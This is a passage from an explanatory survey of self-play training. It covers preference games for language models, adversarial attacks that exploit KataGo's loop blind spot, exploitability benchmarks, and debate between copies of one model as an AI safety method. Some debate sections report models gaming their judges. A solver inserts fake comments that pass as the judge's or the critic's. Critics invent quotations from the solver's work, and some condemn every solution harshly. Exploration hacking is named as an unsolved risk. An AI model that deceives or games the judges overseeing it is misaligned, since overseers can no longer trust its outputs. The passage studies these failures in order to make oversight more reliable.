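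*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the instability differently. It describes SPIN as a game between the language model and a reward function. The reward function is trained to score expert answers above the model's, and the model is trained to close the gap. SPIN places no limit on these scores. If the model's answer is at least as good as the expert's, the reward function is still trained to score the expert's higher, and it can end up fitting accidental differences between them.

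Li and colleagues add a penalty on squared scores, which keeps the ideal scores within fixed limits. In their experiments, SPIN's gradients (the signals that determine each update) fell in size from around 10,000 to about 0.0001, while the new method's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. The new method usually did better than SPIN on four benchmarks, though on the largest model the final differences were at most 1.4 points. Their convergence proof requires bounded scores and a simpler loss than SPIN's usual one. It applies to the average of all the models produced during training, not to the last one, which developers use.

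### Competing for a judge's preference

To do better than imitation allows, training needs a reward that can rank a model's answer above the human one. Preference games get this reward from a judge, which may be a person or a model. P(*y* ≻ *y′*) is the probability that the judge prefers answer *y* to answer *y′*, and P(π ≻ π′) is the average of that probability when policy π writes *y* and policy π′ writes *y′*. The learner's objective depends on which rival policy it is compared with.

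| Rival | What the learner maximises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed policy μ | P(π ≻ μ) | A best response to μ, which may lose to other policies |
| The latest version, πₜ | P(π ≻ πₜ), repeated as πₜ changes | Possible cycling |
| The worst case | The minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all π′ | An equilibrium, which no policy beats more than half the time |

Methods of all three kinds usually add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Nash equilibrium as a goal for training language models.

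The choice matters most when preferences are cyclic. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a classic example with three answers and three groups of people. Suppose the groups have these sizes:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | A | B | C |
| 33% | B | C | A |
| 33% | C | A | B |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with 67% of people preferring A to B, 67% preferring B to C, and 66% preferring C to A.

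Standard RLHF gives each answer a single score and assumes that the probability of preferring *y* to *y′* depends only on the difference between their scores. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the training data compares every pair equally often, A gets a slightly higher score than the others, and a model that maximises the score always gives A, although two thirds of people prefer C to A. If the second group had the extra 1% instead of the first, the model would always give B. Leaving one of the three pairs out of the data can also change the winner.

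The equilibrium is to give A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%, and these percentages change only slightly when the group sizes change. Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture like this better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. It avoids always giving one group its first choice and another its last, though it doesn't give more people their first choice. Pásztor and colleagues object that the same question gets different answers at random, which may be undesirable where consistency matters.

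### Are judges' preferences cyclic?

Language models often act as judges because they are cheaper than people, and evidence suggests that their preferences contain cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests this by extending AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. It concludes that results against a single opponent do not reliably measure a model's ability, and proposes tournaments instead. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the cycles as significant even in GPT-4's judgements, and notes that six prompts for the judge had done little to remove them.

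These cycles may need different treatment from disagreements between people. *ELSPR* treats them as inconsistencies to remove from the data used to train judges. An equilibrium would instead build them into the model's behaviour, because it is defined only by that judge's verdicts. If a judge prefers C to A because of a quirk in how it compares texts, the model learns to mix its answers for no good reason.

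It is also unclear how much cycles matter in practice. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Balduzzi and colleagues' decomposition to preferences. Its judge computes a score for each answer, as in RLHF, and adds a cyclic term that depends on the pair. On a benchmark for reward models, this raised a small judge's accuracy by 1.23 percentage points over the baseline. The modest gain suggests that a single score captures most of what that benchmark tests.

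### Training towards the equilibrium

Fictitious play would find the equilibrium of a preference game, but it requires the developer to store and run many old language models. Munos and colleagues instead propose Nash-MD, which needs only the current policy πₜ and the frozen reference model μ. The learner's rival blends the two:

π′(*y*) ∝ πₜ(*y*)^(1−β) · μ(*y*)^β

At β = 0 the learner plays against its current self, and at β = 1 it plays against the reference model. A KL penalty of strength τ also anchors the learner to the reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that when the step sizes and the blend follow a set schedule, the last iterate approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. After *T* updates, its KL distance from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)). Weakening the penalty brings this equilibrium closer to the unpenalised one, but halving τ quadruples the bound.

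They tried the method on summarising text, and a large language model, PaLM 2, judged the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which PaLM 2 preferred each trained model to three others.

| Rival in training | Against the starting model | Against the model trained with β = 1 | Against the model trained with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model only (β = 1) | 94.3% | 50% | 21.1% |
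| Blend, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 65.8% | 31.0% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 83.7% | 59.2% |
| Current self (β = 0) | 98.3% | 78.9% | 50% |

The model that trained only against the starting model was the worst at beating it, so it had not found a best response. The same was true of the card-game learners that trained only against a scripted player. Training against a blend of the current model and a little of the starting model worked better than pure self-play, and an ordinary RLHF model was about level with pure self-play. Munos and colleagues caution against reading these results as a ranking, because they used the same untuned settings for every preference-game method.

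Another option is to bring back the opponent pool. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that training against one rival at a time leads to oscillation, so they train the model against several of its past versions at once. Their convergence guarantee again applies to the average policy rather than the final one.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the last iterate can converge without an anchor. Its method, optimistic multiplicative weights, takes a provisional step based on the previous round's results, then returns to where it started and takes the real step based on how moves do against the provisional policy. In rock-paper-scissors with the step size used earlier, this brings the learner about 0.17% closer to equilibrium per update, while the ordinary rule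 takes it about 0.17% further away. This method leaves no shift to correct afterwards, but progress is much slower than the 1.8% with an anchor.

The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. This assumption is natural for rock-paper-scissors but implausible for a language model, because many of its possible answers are nonsense that no equilibrium would use. The paper also cites a 2024 result that the last iterate of this and many similar methods can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two moves per player.

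### Answers the model never tries

These convergence results mostly assume the judge's preferences are known. In practice, a developer learns them by asking the judge to compare particular answers, and the model's current policy determines which answers the judge sees. A good answer that the model almost never writes may go undiscovered, just as a learner gets no practice against moves that a frozen opponent never makes.

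Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be a severe problem by constructing a game in which a standard iterative method makes almost no progress until the number of samples is exponentially large in 1/β, where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 0.01, their bound implies at least a 90% chance of failure with up to about 1.8 billion samples, but with β = 0.1 it rules out nothing. The game is a worst case, so the result doesn't show what usually happens.

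Their remedy adds a second policy, the explorer, which searches for rivals that expose poorly tested parts of the game. It plays a similar role to the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. The judge compares the explorer's answers with those of earlier versions of the model. A simplified version of the method, tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, outperformed existing RLHF and equilibrium methods with the same amount of computation.

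### Letting one player answer second

Pásztor and colleagues change the game instead of the training method. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader writes an answer, and the Follower reads it and tries to write one that the judge will prefer. The Leader tries to write an answer that is hard to improve on.

In the example with three groups, the Follower can always find an answer that about two thirds of people prefer to the Leader's. The Leader's best choice is A, which loses to C by 66% to 34%, while B and C would each lose by 67% to 33%. Without KL penalties, neither player gains by randomising, so this solution avoids the inconsistency of the equilibrium mixture, but it leaves the Leader with an answer that is openly exploitable.

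The Follower uses that weakness to search for other answers. Given A, it offers C; given C, it offers B; and given B, it offers A. A user who keeps asking for another version sees all three answers and can stop at the one they like. The Follower also has an easier learning problem than a player in ordinary self-play, because it responds to an answer it is given rather than to a policy that keeps changing.

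In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower beat both RLHF and equilibrium baselines, while the Leader did about as well as the equilibrium policy. The advantage therefore came from the second answer, which had a draft to improve on and took extra computation. The Follower could also improve answers from models it had not trained with.

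## Testing the result with frozen baselines and trained adversaries

A learner that plays its current self wins about half its games whether or not it is improving, so developers need a fixed opponent to measure it against. An earlier snapshot of the learner is the easiest one to get.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 without any human games, generated all its training games with a frozen snapshot called the "best player." DeepMind regularly played the newest network against this snapshot for 400 games and replaced the snapshot only if the new network won more than 55%. A network exactly as strong as the snapshot passes this test about 2% of the time, compared with about half the time in Samuel's original procedure, which used a single game. The stricter test also rejects some real improvements, since a network whose true win rate is 55% passes only about half the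 time.

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the gate and always generated games with the latest network. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero, so the gate was not essential in Go.

Playing more games protects a gate from luck, but not from cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

### Rewarding an agent for beating its frozen self

Some developers use a frozen copy to set the reward in tasks that have no opponent. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to two tasks, one of which is finding a short round trip through a set of cities. The agent and a frozen copy of its best past version start with the same cities and take turns adding a stop to their own routes. The agent earns 1 if its final route is shorter than the copy's and −1 if it is longer.

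This reward adjusts to the difficulty of each problem because the copy has to solve the same problem. A fixed target based on past scores would punish the agent for finding a perfect route through an unusually spread-out set of cities. With 100 cities, the best version of the method found routes 3.2% longer than the shortest possible. Three versions without the step-by-step comparison found routes 18% to 44% longer than the shortest possible, although they could search twice as much.

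The drawback is that the reward ignores how much the agent wins or loses by. Pirnay and colleagues warn that an agent training against a changing version of itself can get better at beating itself while its routes get worse. They don't report measuring this, but a small example shows how it could happen. Suppose there are three equally common types of problem, and each new snapshot replaces the last.

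| Snapshot | Route length, type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Third | 8 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Fourth | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Each snapshot beats the previous one on two of the three types, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's gate comfortably. But the average route gets longer every time, and the fourth snapshot loses to the first on every problem. Route lengths can't form a cycle on their own, so the cycle appears only because the reward turns them into wins and losses.

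Pirnay and colleagues' remedy is to compare the learner and the frozen copy on the task itself. Every 400 episodes, the program runs both on the same fixed set of problems (300 for the routes) and adds up each one's scores. The learner replaces the copy only if its total is better. In the example, the second snapshot would fail this test.

### Ratings among one's own snapshots

A competitive game usually has no equivalent of route length, so developers often compute Elo ratings from games between snapshots. A win rate of two thirds corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points. If each snapshot in the table played only the one before it, the ratings would rise by about 120 points at each step, about 360 in total, even though the fourth snapshot never beats the first.

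Playing more varied opponents would expose this particular cycle. The KataGo project, which trains a strong open-source Go program on volunteers' computers, has rated its networks with over 2.1 million games. It matches a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns on its website that the ratings "might still be mildly inflated" because the networks only play one another.

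Ratings can inflate without any cycle. Networks from one training run tend to share habits, and a new network that exploits such a habit gains rating points without improving against other opponents. A worse problem arises when every network has the same weakness and none of them exploits it. No network then loses a game because of the weakness, so the ratings don't reflect it.

Fixed opponents from outside the training run avoid this drift, but each one tests only a few skills. In *FootsiesGym*, the fighting-game benchmark, one test opponent never does anything. As the trained agents improved, they became more reactive and less likely to attack an opponent who stood still, so more of these matches ran out of time. If this opponent were the only test, the agents would seem to be getting worse, although the change may have made them harder to exploit.

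### Training an adversary against the finished policy

A stronger test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new agent solely to beat it. The new agent faces a one-player problem, as it would against any frozen opponent, but here the developer cares about the score and discards the agent.

The result is a lower bound on exploitability. In a game with a value of 0,

adversary's average winnings ≤ best response's average winnings = exploitability

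because a best response is by definition at least as good as any adversary that training finds. An adversary that wins therefore proves that the policy has a weakness at least that large. An adversary that fails proves very little. Suppose the finished policy always plays paper, and the adversary's training gets stuck on paper too. It earns 0, while the policy's true exploitability is 1.

If adversaries win less often against one policy than against another, the first policy may be less exploitable, or its weaknesses may be harder to find.

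The adversary's training settings can decide the outcome. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 adversaries that differed only in their settings. For each agent, the researchers picked out the most damaging 5% of adversaries, and these groups overlapped little from one agent to the next. They conclude that a tester has to tune the adversary separately for each defence. (These adversaries tampered with what the agent observed instead of playing against it, but an adversary that learns to play also depends on its settings.)

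In Go, an adversary can also use the frozen policy while it plans. Programs like AlphaZero choose moves by searching ahead, and in ordinary self-play they use their own network to predict the opponent's moves. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues developed a method called approximate best response, in which the adversary's search uses the target's network instead. Wang and colleagues, who developed a similar attack at the same time, report that this method beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy did not search, and in 65% when it searched 800 positions per move.

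### The KataGo adversaries

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to attack KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights. It started from random play and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A beginner would lose every game to the full program, so the adversary first faced early, weak snapshots of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest network with more and more search.

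The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go, then passing too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used about 0.1% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

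They repeated the attack against this patched version and found a much deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that loops back on itself, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group.

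This adversary won every game against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of games. That puts KataGo's exploitability at at least about 0.95, where 1 means losing every game, if a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the adversary plays each colour equally often. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

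Two other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win.

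Millions of self-play games had not removed this weakness, probably because copies of KataGo don't try to capture groups in this way, so the learner gained nothing from knowing how to defend them. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails when the group forms a loop.

### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, the KataGo project started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network that searched just 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it started winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

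In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, in which KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The other used a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods. The table combines their results with those from Wang and colleagues and from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

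| Program attacked | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop attack with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
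| After nine rounds of defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different kind of mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and the rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. Most of the other reliable attacks were loop attacks with different shapes. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed this for the new adversary in the nine-round experiment and for the attack on the transformer. The variations look minor to human players and are no harder for them to defend against, but each defended network had apparently learned to handle only the shapes it had encountered.

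The nine-round experiment also shows how testing against past opponents can mislead. With at least a little search, each defended version beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. Each adversary generally beat the earlier defended versions. A developer who tested the final version against the first eight adversaries would have seen it almost never lose. But the new adversary, which Tseng and colleagues trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against it after using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

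The defence did help, since that adversary won only 4% of games once the program searched 4,096 positions per move, and further training did not help. The ninth-round adversary could still win at much higher levels of search, but it took more computation to train, so Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by how much computation an attacker needs. No program plays a game as complex as Go perfectly, so some winning strategy always exists, and the practical question is how hard it is to find. The attacks were the bottleneck in their experiment, taking 18 times as much computation as the defences.

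The transformer result suggests that the original type of network did not cause the weakness, which leaves self-play itself as a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying policy-space response oracles or the moving anchor used in DeepNash, which might discover loop attacks during training. Neither Tseng's team nor Wang's tested these methods on Go.

The KataGo project began switching its self-play to transformers in August 2026. These networks are stronger than its earlier ones, but there appears to be no published test of them against newly trained adversaries. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker and had far less training, so its failure doesn't prove that the new networks would fail too.

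### Which training methods are hardest to exploit

In smaller games a computer can find the true best response, which removes the doubt about whether a better adversary exists. For years researchers did this mostly in very small games such as Leduc hold'em, where players can face only 936 situations. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made it practical for five games with between 6 and 27 million situations each.

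One game is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns making claims about all four. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each of these two games has two variants, which differ in whether a player who picks an occupied cell chooses again or loses the turn. The researchers store each game in a form about 1,000 times smaller than its full tree of possible plays, so calculating a policy's exploitability takes less than two minutes on an ordinary computer.

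The study compared seven training methods. For each method and game, it tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, which makes 5,250 runs. It then retrained the five best combinations for each method and game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

| Method | Based on | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Ordinary policy gradients in self-play | Lowest overall, with the three about level |
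| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close to the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | A moving anchor | Close to the lowest in a few cases, usually higher |
| Policy-space response oracles | Double oracle | Much higher, apart from some runs in one game |
| ESCHER | Minimising regret at each decision | Much higher in every game |

Policy-gradient methods, of which PPO is among the most widely used, adjust a network directly towards moves that earned more reward. None of the four specialised methods did better than them, either in exploitability or in games against them. The gaps could be large. With policy-space response oracles, nine in ten combinations of settings had an exploitability above 0.75 in hidden tic-tac-toe and in one version of hidden Hex. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of magnetic mirror descent on the same games,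 its exploitability was about 0.14 and 0.20.

This seems to contradict the theory that self-play with small steps cycles. The entropy bonus, a reward for varied choices, probably damps the cycling as an anchor does. The best average results came from bonuses with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults for PPO in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Earlier studies that found ordinary self-play easy to exploit may have used too small a bonus.

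Fictitious play may also be at a disadvantage in these games because it is slow. Rudolph and colleagues ran it for 512 rounds with exact best responses and no neural networks. In three of the games, the strategies it produced were roughly 200 to 800 times as exploitable as those from a method that minimises regret at each decision. A neural version follows the same slow process, and its best responses are only approximate.

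The comparison has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Four of the five games are similar to one another, and the study includes only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles, which have dozens of later variants. Early experiments suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer training might change their ranking. The search for policy-gradient settings also started from an entropy bonus already known to work in similar games, while the search for neural fictitious self-play started from settings for Leduc hold'em. The results are good evidence that well-tuned self-play is a strong baseline, but weaker evidence that the other methods can't match it.

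### When the strongest agent is not the hardest to exploit

*FootsiesGym* compared four methods in a game too large for exact calculation. Two used PPO in self-play, one with a constant entropy bonus and the other with a bonus that shrank during training. The third was EMAgnet, the running-average anchor, and the fourth mixed self-play with prioritised sampling from a pool of past snapshots. The researchers trained five agents with each method, then trained three adversaries against the final version of each agent.

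The methods were matched against each other, with 2,400 games per pairing. The pool-trained agents did best, and EMAgnet came second, ahead of both kinds of PPO. Against the trained adversaries, however, EMAgnet lost most often. The pool-trained agents did significantly better than EMAgnet in this test, but no method differed significantly from either kind of PPO. A developer who looked only at the matches between methods would have ranked EMAgnet above PPO and missed that it lost to trained adversaries at least as often.

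These results are less favourable to EMAgnet than those of Maidment and colleagues. The difference could come from the game or from the settings, since *FootsiesGym* tuned all four methods only by brief trial and error. The paper makes no firm claim about which is better.

The adversaries probably missed some weaknesses too. The game has a special attack that requires holding the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then releasing it while moving, which happens about 0.001% of the time in random play. The trained agents almost never learned to use it, and a larger entropy bonus might make it even harder to learn, because the bonus rewards varied moves. The adversaries trained with the same method and settings as one of the PPO variants, so they are unlikely to have discovered the attack or exposed any weakness in the agents' defense against it.

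## Debate between copies of one model

KataGo's mistakes are easy to confirm because the rules of Go decide who won. Many language model tasks have no such rules, and the answers may be too hard for a person to check alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using self-play to train models for these tasks. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the developer can use the answers without running the debates.

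Both debaters can be the same network with different instructions. This keeps them evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. In most later versions, one copy, usually called Alice, answers the question, and the other, Bob, criticises the answer.

### The case for honesty

The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. The question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million), and the judge can only add numbers and test one number for primality. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half's count must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after 20 rounds only one number remains,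 which the judge tests. Alice loses if her total is wrong and Bob picks a wrong half every time, but she cannot lose if her total is correct and she keeps telling the truth.

They generalise this using complexity theory. A polynomial-time judge is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. On its own, such a judge can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can settle any problem in the broader class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

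This theorem assumes perfect debaters, which training will not produce. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but not mislead the judge on purpose, though they call this "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, but with no lies left to refute, they forget how to refute them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. They note that a pool of past opponents sometimes prevents such cycles but is not guaranteed to.

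"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate with two search programs rather than trained debaters. Both programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. This suggests that honesty wins under strong play, at least in this game, but not that training would find the honest strategy.

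Later theory dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the player arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited. But a higher payoff for honesty helps only if training finds the honest policy. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a developer would have to show that training had reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. Rewards that stop rising are evidence only of a local equilibrium, like the one that trapped the teams playing scissors in team rock-paper-scissors. The main risk the sketch identifies is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying behaviour that training would reward, and it describes the lack of a way to rule this out as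 a major gap.

### What each kind of critic would reward

The developer can freeze Bob, train it alongside Alice, or draw it from a pool of past critics. These choices create different incentives. Suppose, for example, that a wrong answer contains one of two errors, and Bob can check for only one. The judge accepts a correct answer 80% of the time. It accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time if Bob checks for the error it contains, and 90% of the time otherwise.

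| Critic | Correct answer wins | Error 1 wins | Error 2 wins | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 90% | Either error |
| Frozen, checks only for error 1 | 80% | 10% | 90% | Error 2 |
| Pool, half checking for each error | 80% | 50% | 50% | Correct answers |
| Pool, nine checking for error 1 and one for error 2 | 80% | 18% | 82% | Error 2 |

A frozen critic and a frozen judge together act as a single fixed judge. This combined judge may be better than the original, but Alice can still learn to exploit whatever it misses. Freezing is not always harmful, though, because a frozen critic that checked for each error half the time would reward correct answers for as long as training lasted.

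A critic trained alongside Alice learns to look for whichever error Alice is making. Giving correct answers is then an equilibrium, provided Bob checks for each error at least 12.5% of the time. But once Alice always answers correctly, Bob wins 20% of the time whatever it checks for, so it has no incentive to keep checking for both errors. If Bob drifts towards checking only for error 1, Alice again benefits from making error 2. Irving and colleagues describe this cycle. A pool can prevent it only if enough of its critics check for each error.

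The example leaves out that a trained critic can also learn arguments that make the judge reject correct answers. If these arguments worked equally well against every answer, Alice would gain nothing by being right.

### Training both debaters

Early work on training debaters assigned them sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters helped judges answer reading-comprehension questions more accurately. But because the debaters could not choose which answer to defend, the experiment did not test whether training leads a model to choose the right one.

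Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate between copies of one model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

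Alice and Bob shared the same weights. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique of it, and the judge gave eight separate verdicts. If six of them favoured Alice, Alice earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. About half the data trained each role.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic trained alongside | 4 | 74.7% |
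| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked,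 so this stability may matter more than the two extra points.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs, and only about half of the data trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge in the same number of steps.

The result also depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with the limits, Bob learned to follow its reward rather than its instructions. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more when Alice lost, and late in training it rarely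 conceded.

Bob seemed better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than at convincing the judge. In a separate test, the researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to reward Bob. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict.

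More turns helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Bob then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made the verdicts more reliable, and Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as with the ordinary judge and no reply.

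To look for cycling, the researchers matched checkpoints of Alice and Bob with opponents from 5% of the training run earlier or later. Alice seemed to improve for the first 40% of training and Bob for roughly the first 25%, and they saw no clear cycling. But as the disc game shows, a slow cycle can go undetected when only neighbouring checkpoints play each other, so matches between more distant checkpoints would be a stronger test.

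The researchers also tried frozen critics in preliminary runs, for which they give no figures. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse. The researchers conclude that training Bob alongside Alice is essential.

### A critic that misled the judge

A smaller experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had more mixed results. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. Alice's accuracy on new problems rose during training and ended higher than with the judge's verdicts alone, but lower than with the correct answers as the reward.

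Meanwhile, the judge became much less reliable. In the four-turn version, its agreement with the correct answers dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

Alice could still improve because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but they earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. This stops working if Bob's attacks become equally effective against correct and wrong solutions.

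Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference from their own results to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), which left it room to improve. The two experiments do agree that a critic rewarded for winning learns to mislead the judge if it can. Google DeepMind's critic had a tight word limit and faced a more capable judge. When the Qwen experiment used the debaters' own model as the judge, the critic also learned to mislead it, but more slowly and less completely. These results come from a single random seed.

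Even without training, whether debate helps depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is how Carro and colleagues summarise the findings of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

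### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this question in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The group then imitated the effect of training by drawing *n* texts at random and keeping the one that the judge scored best for that player. If a pool of *N* texts is ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the probability of keeping the text with rank *r* is

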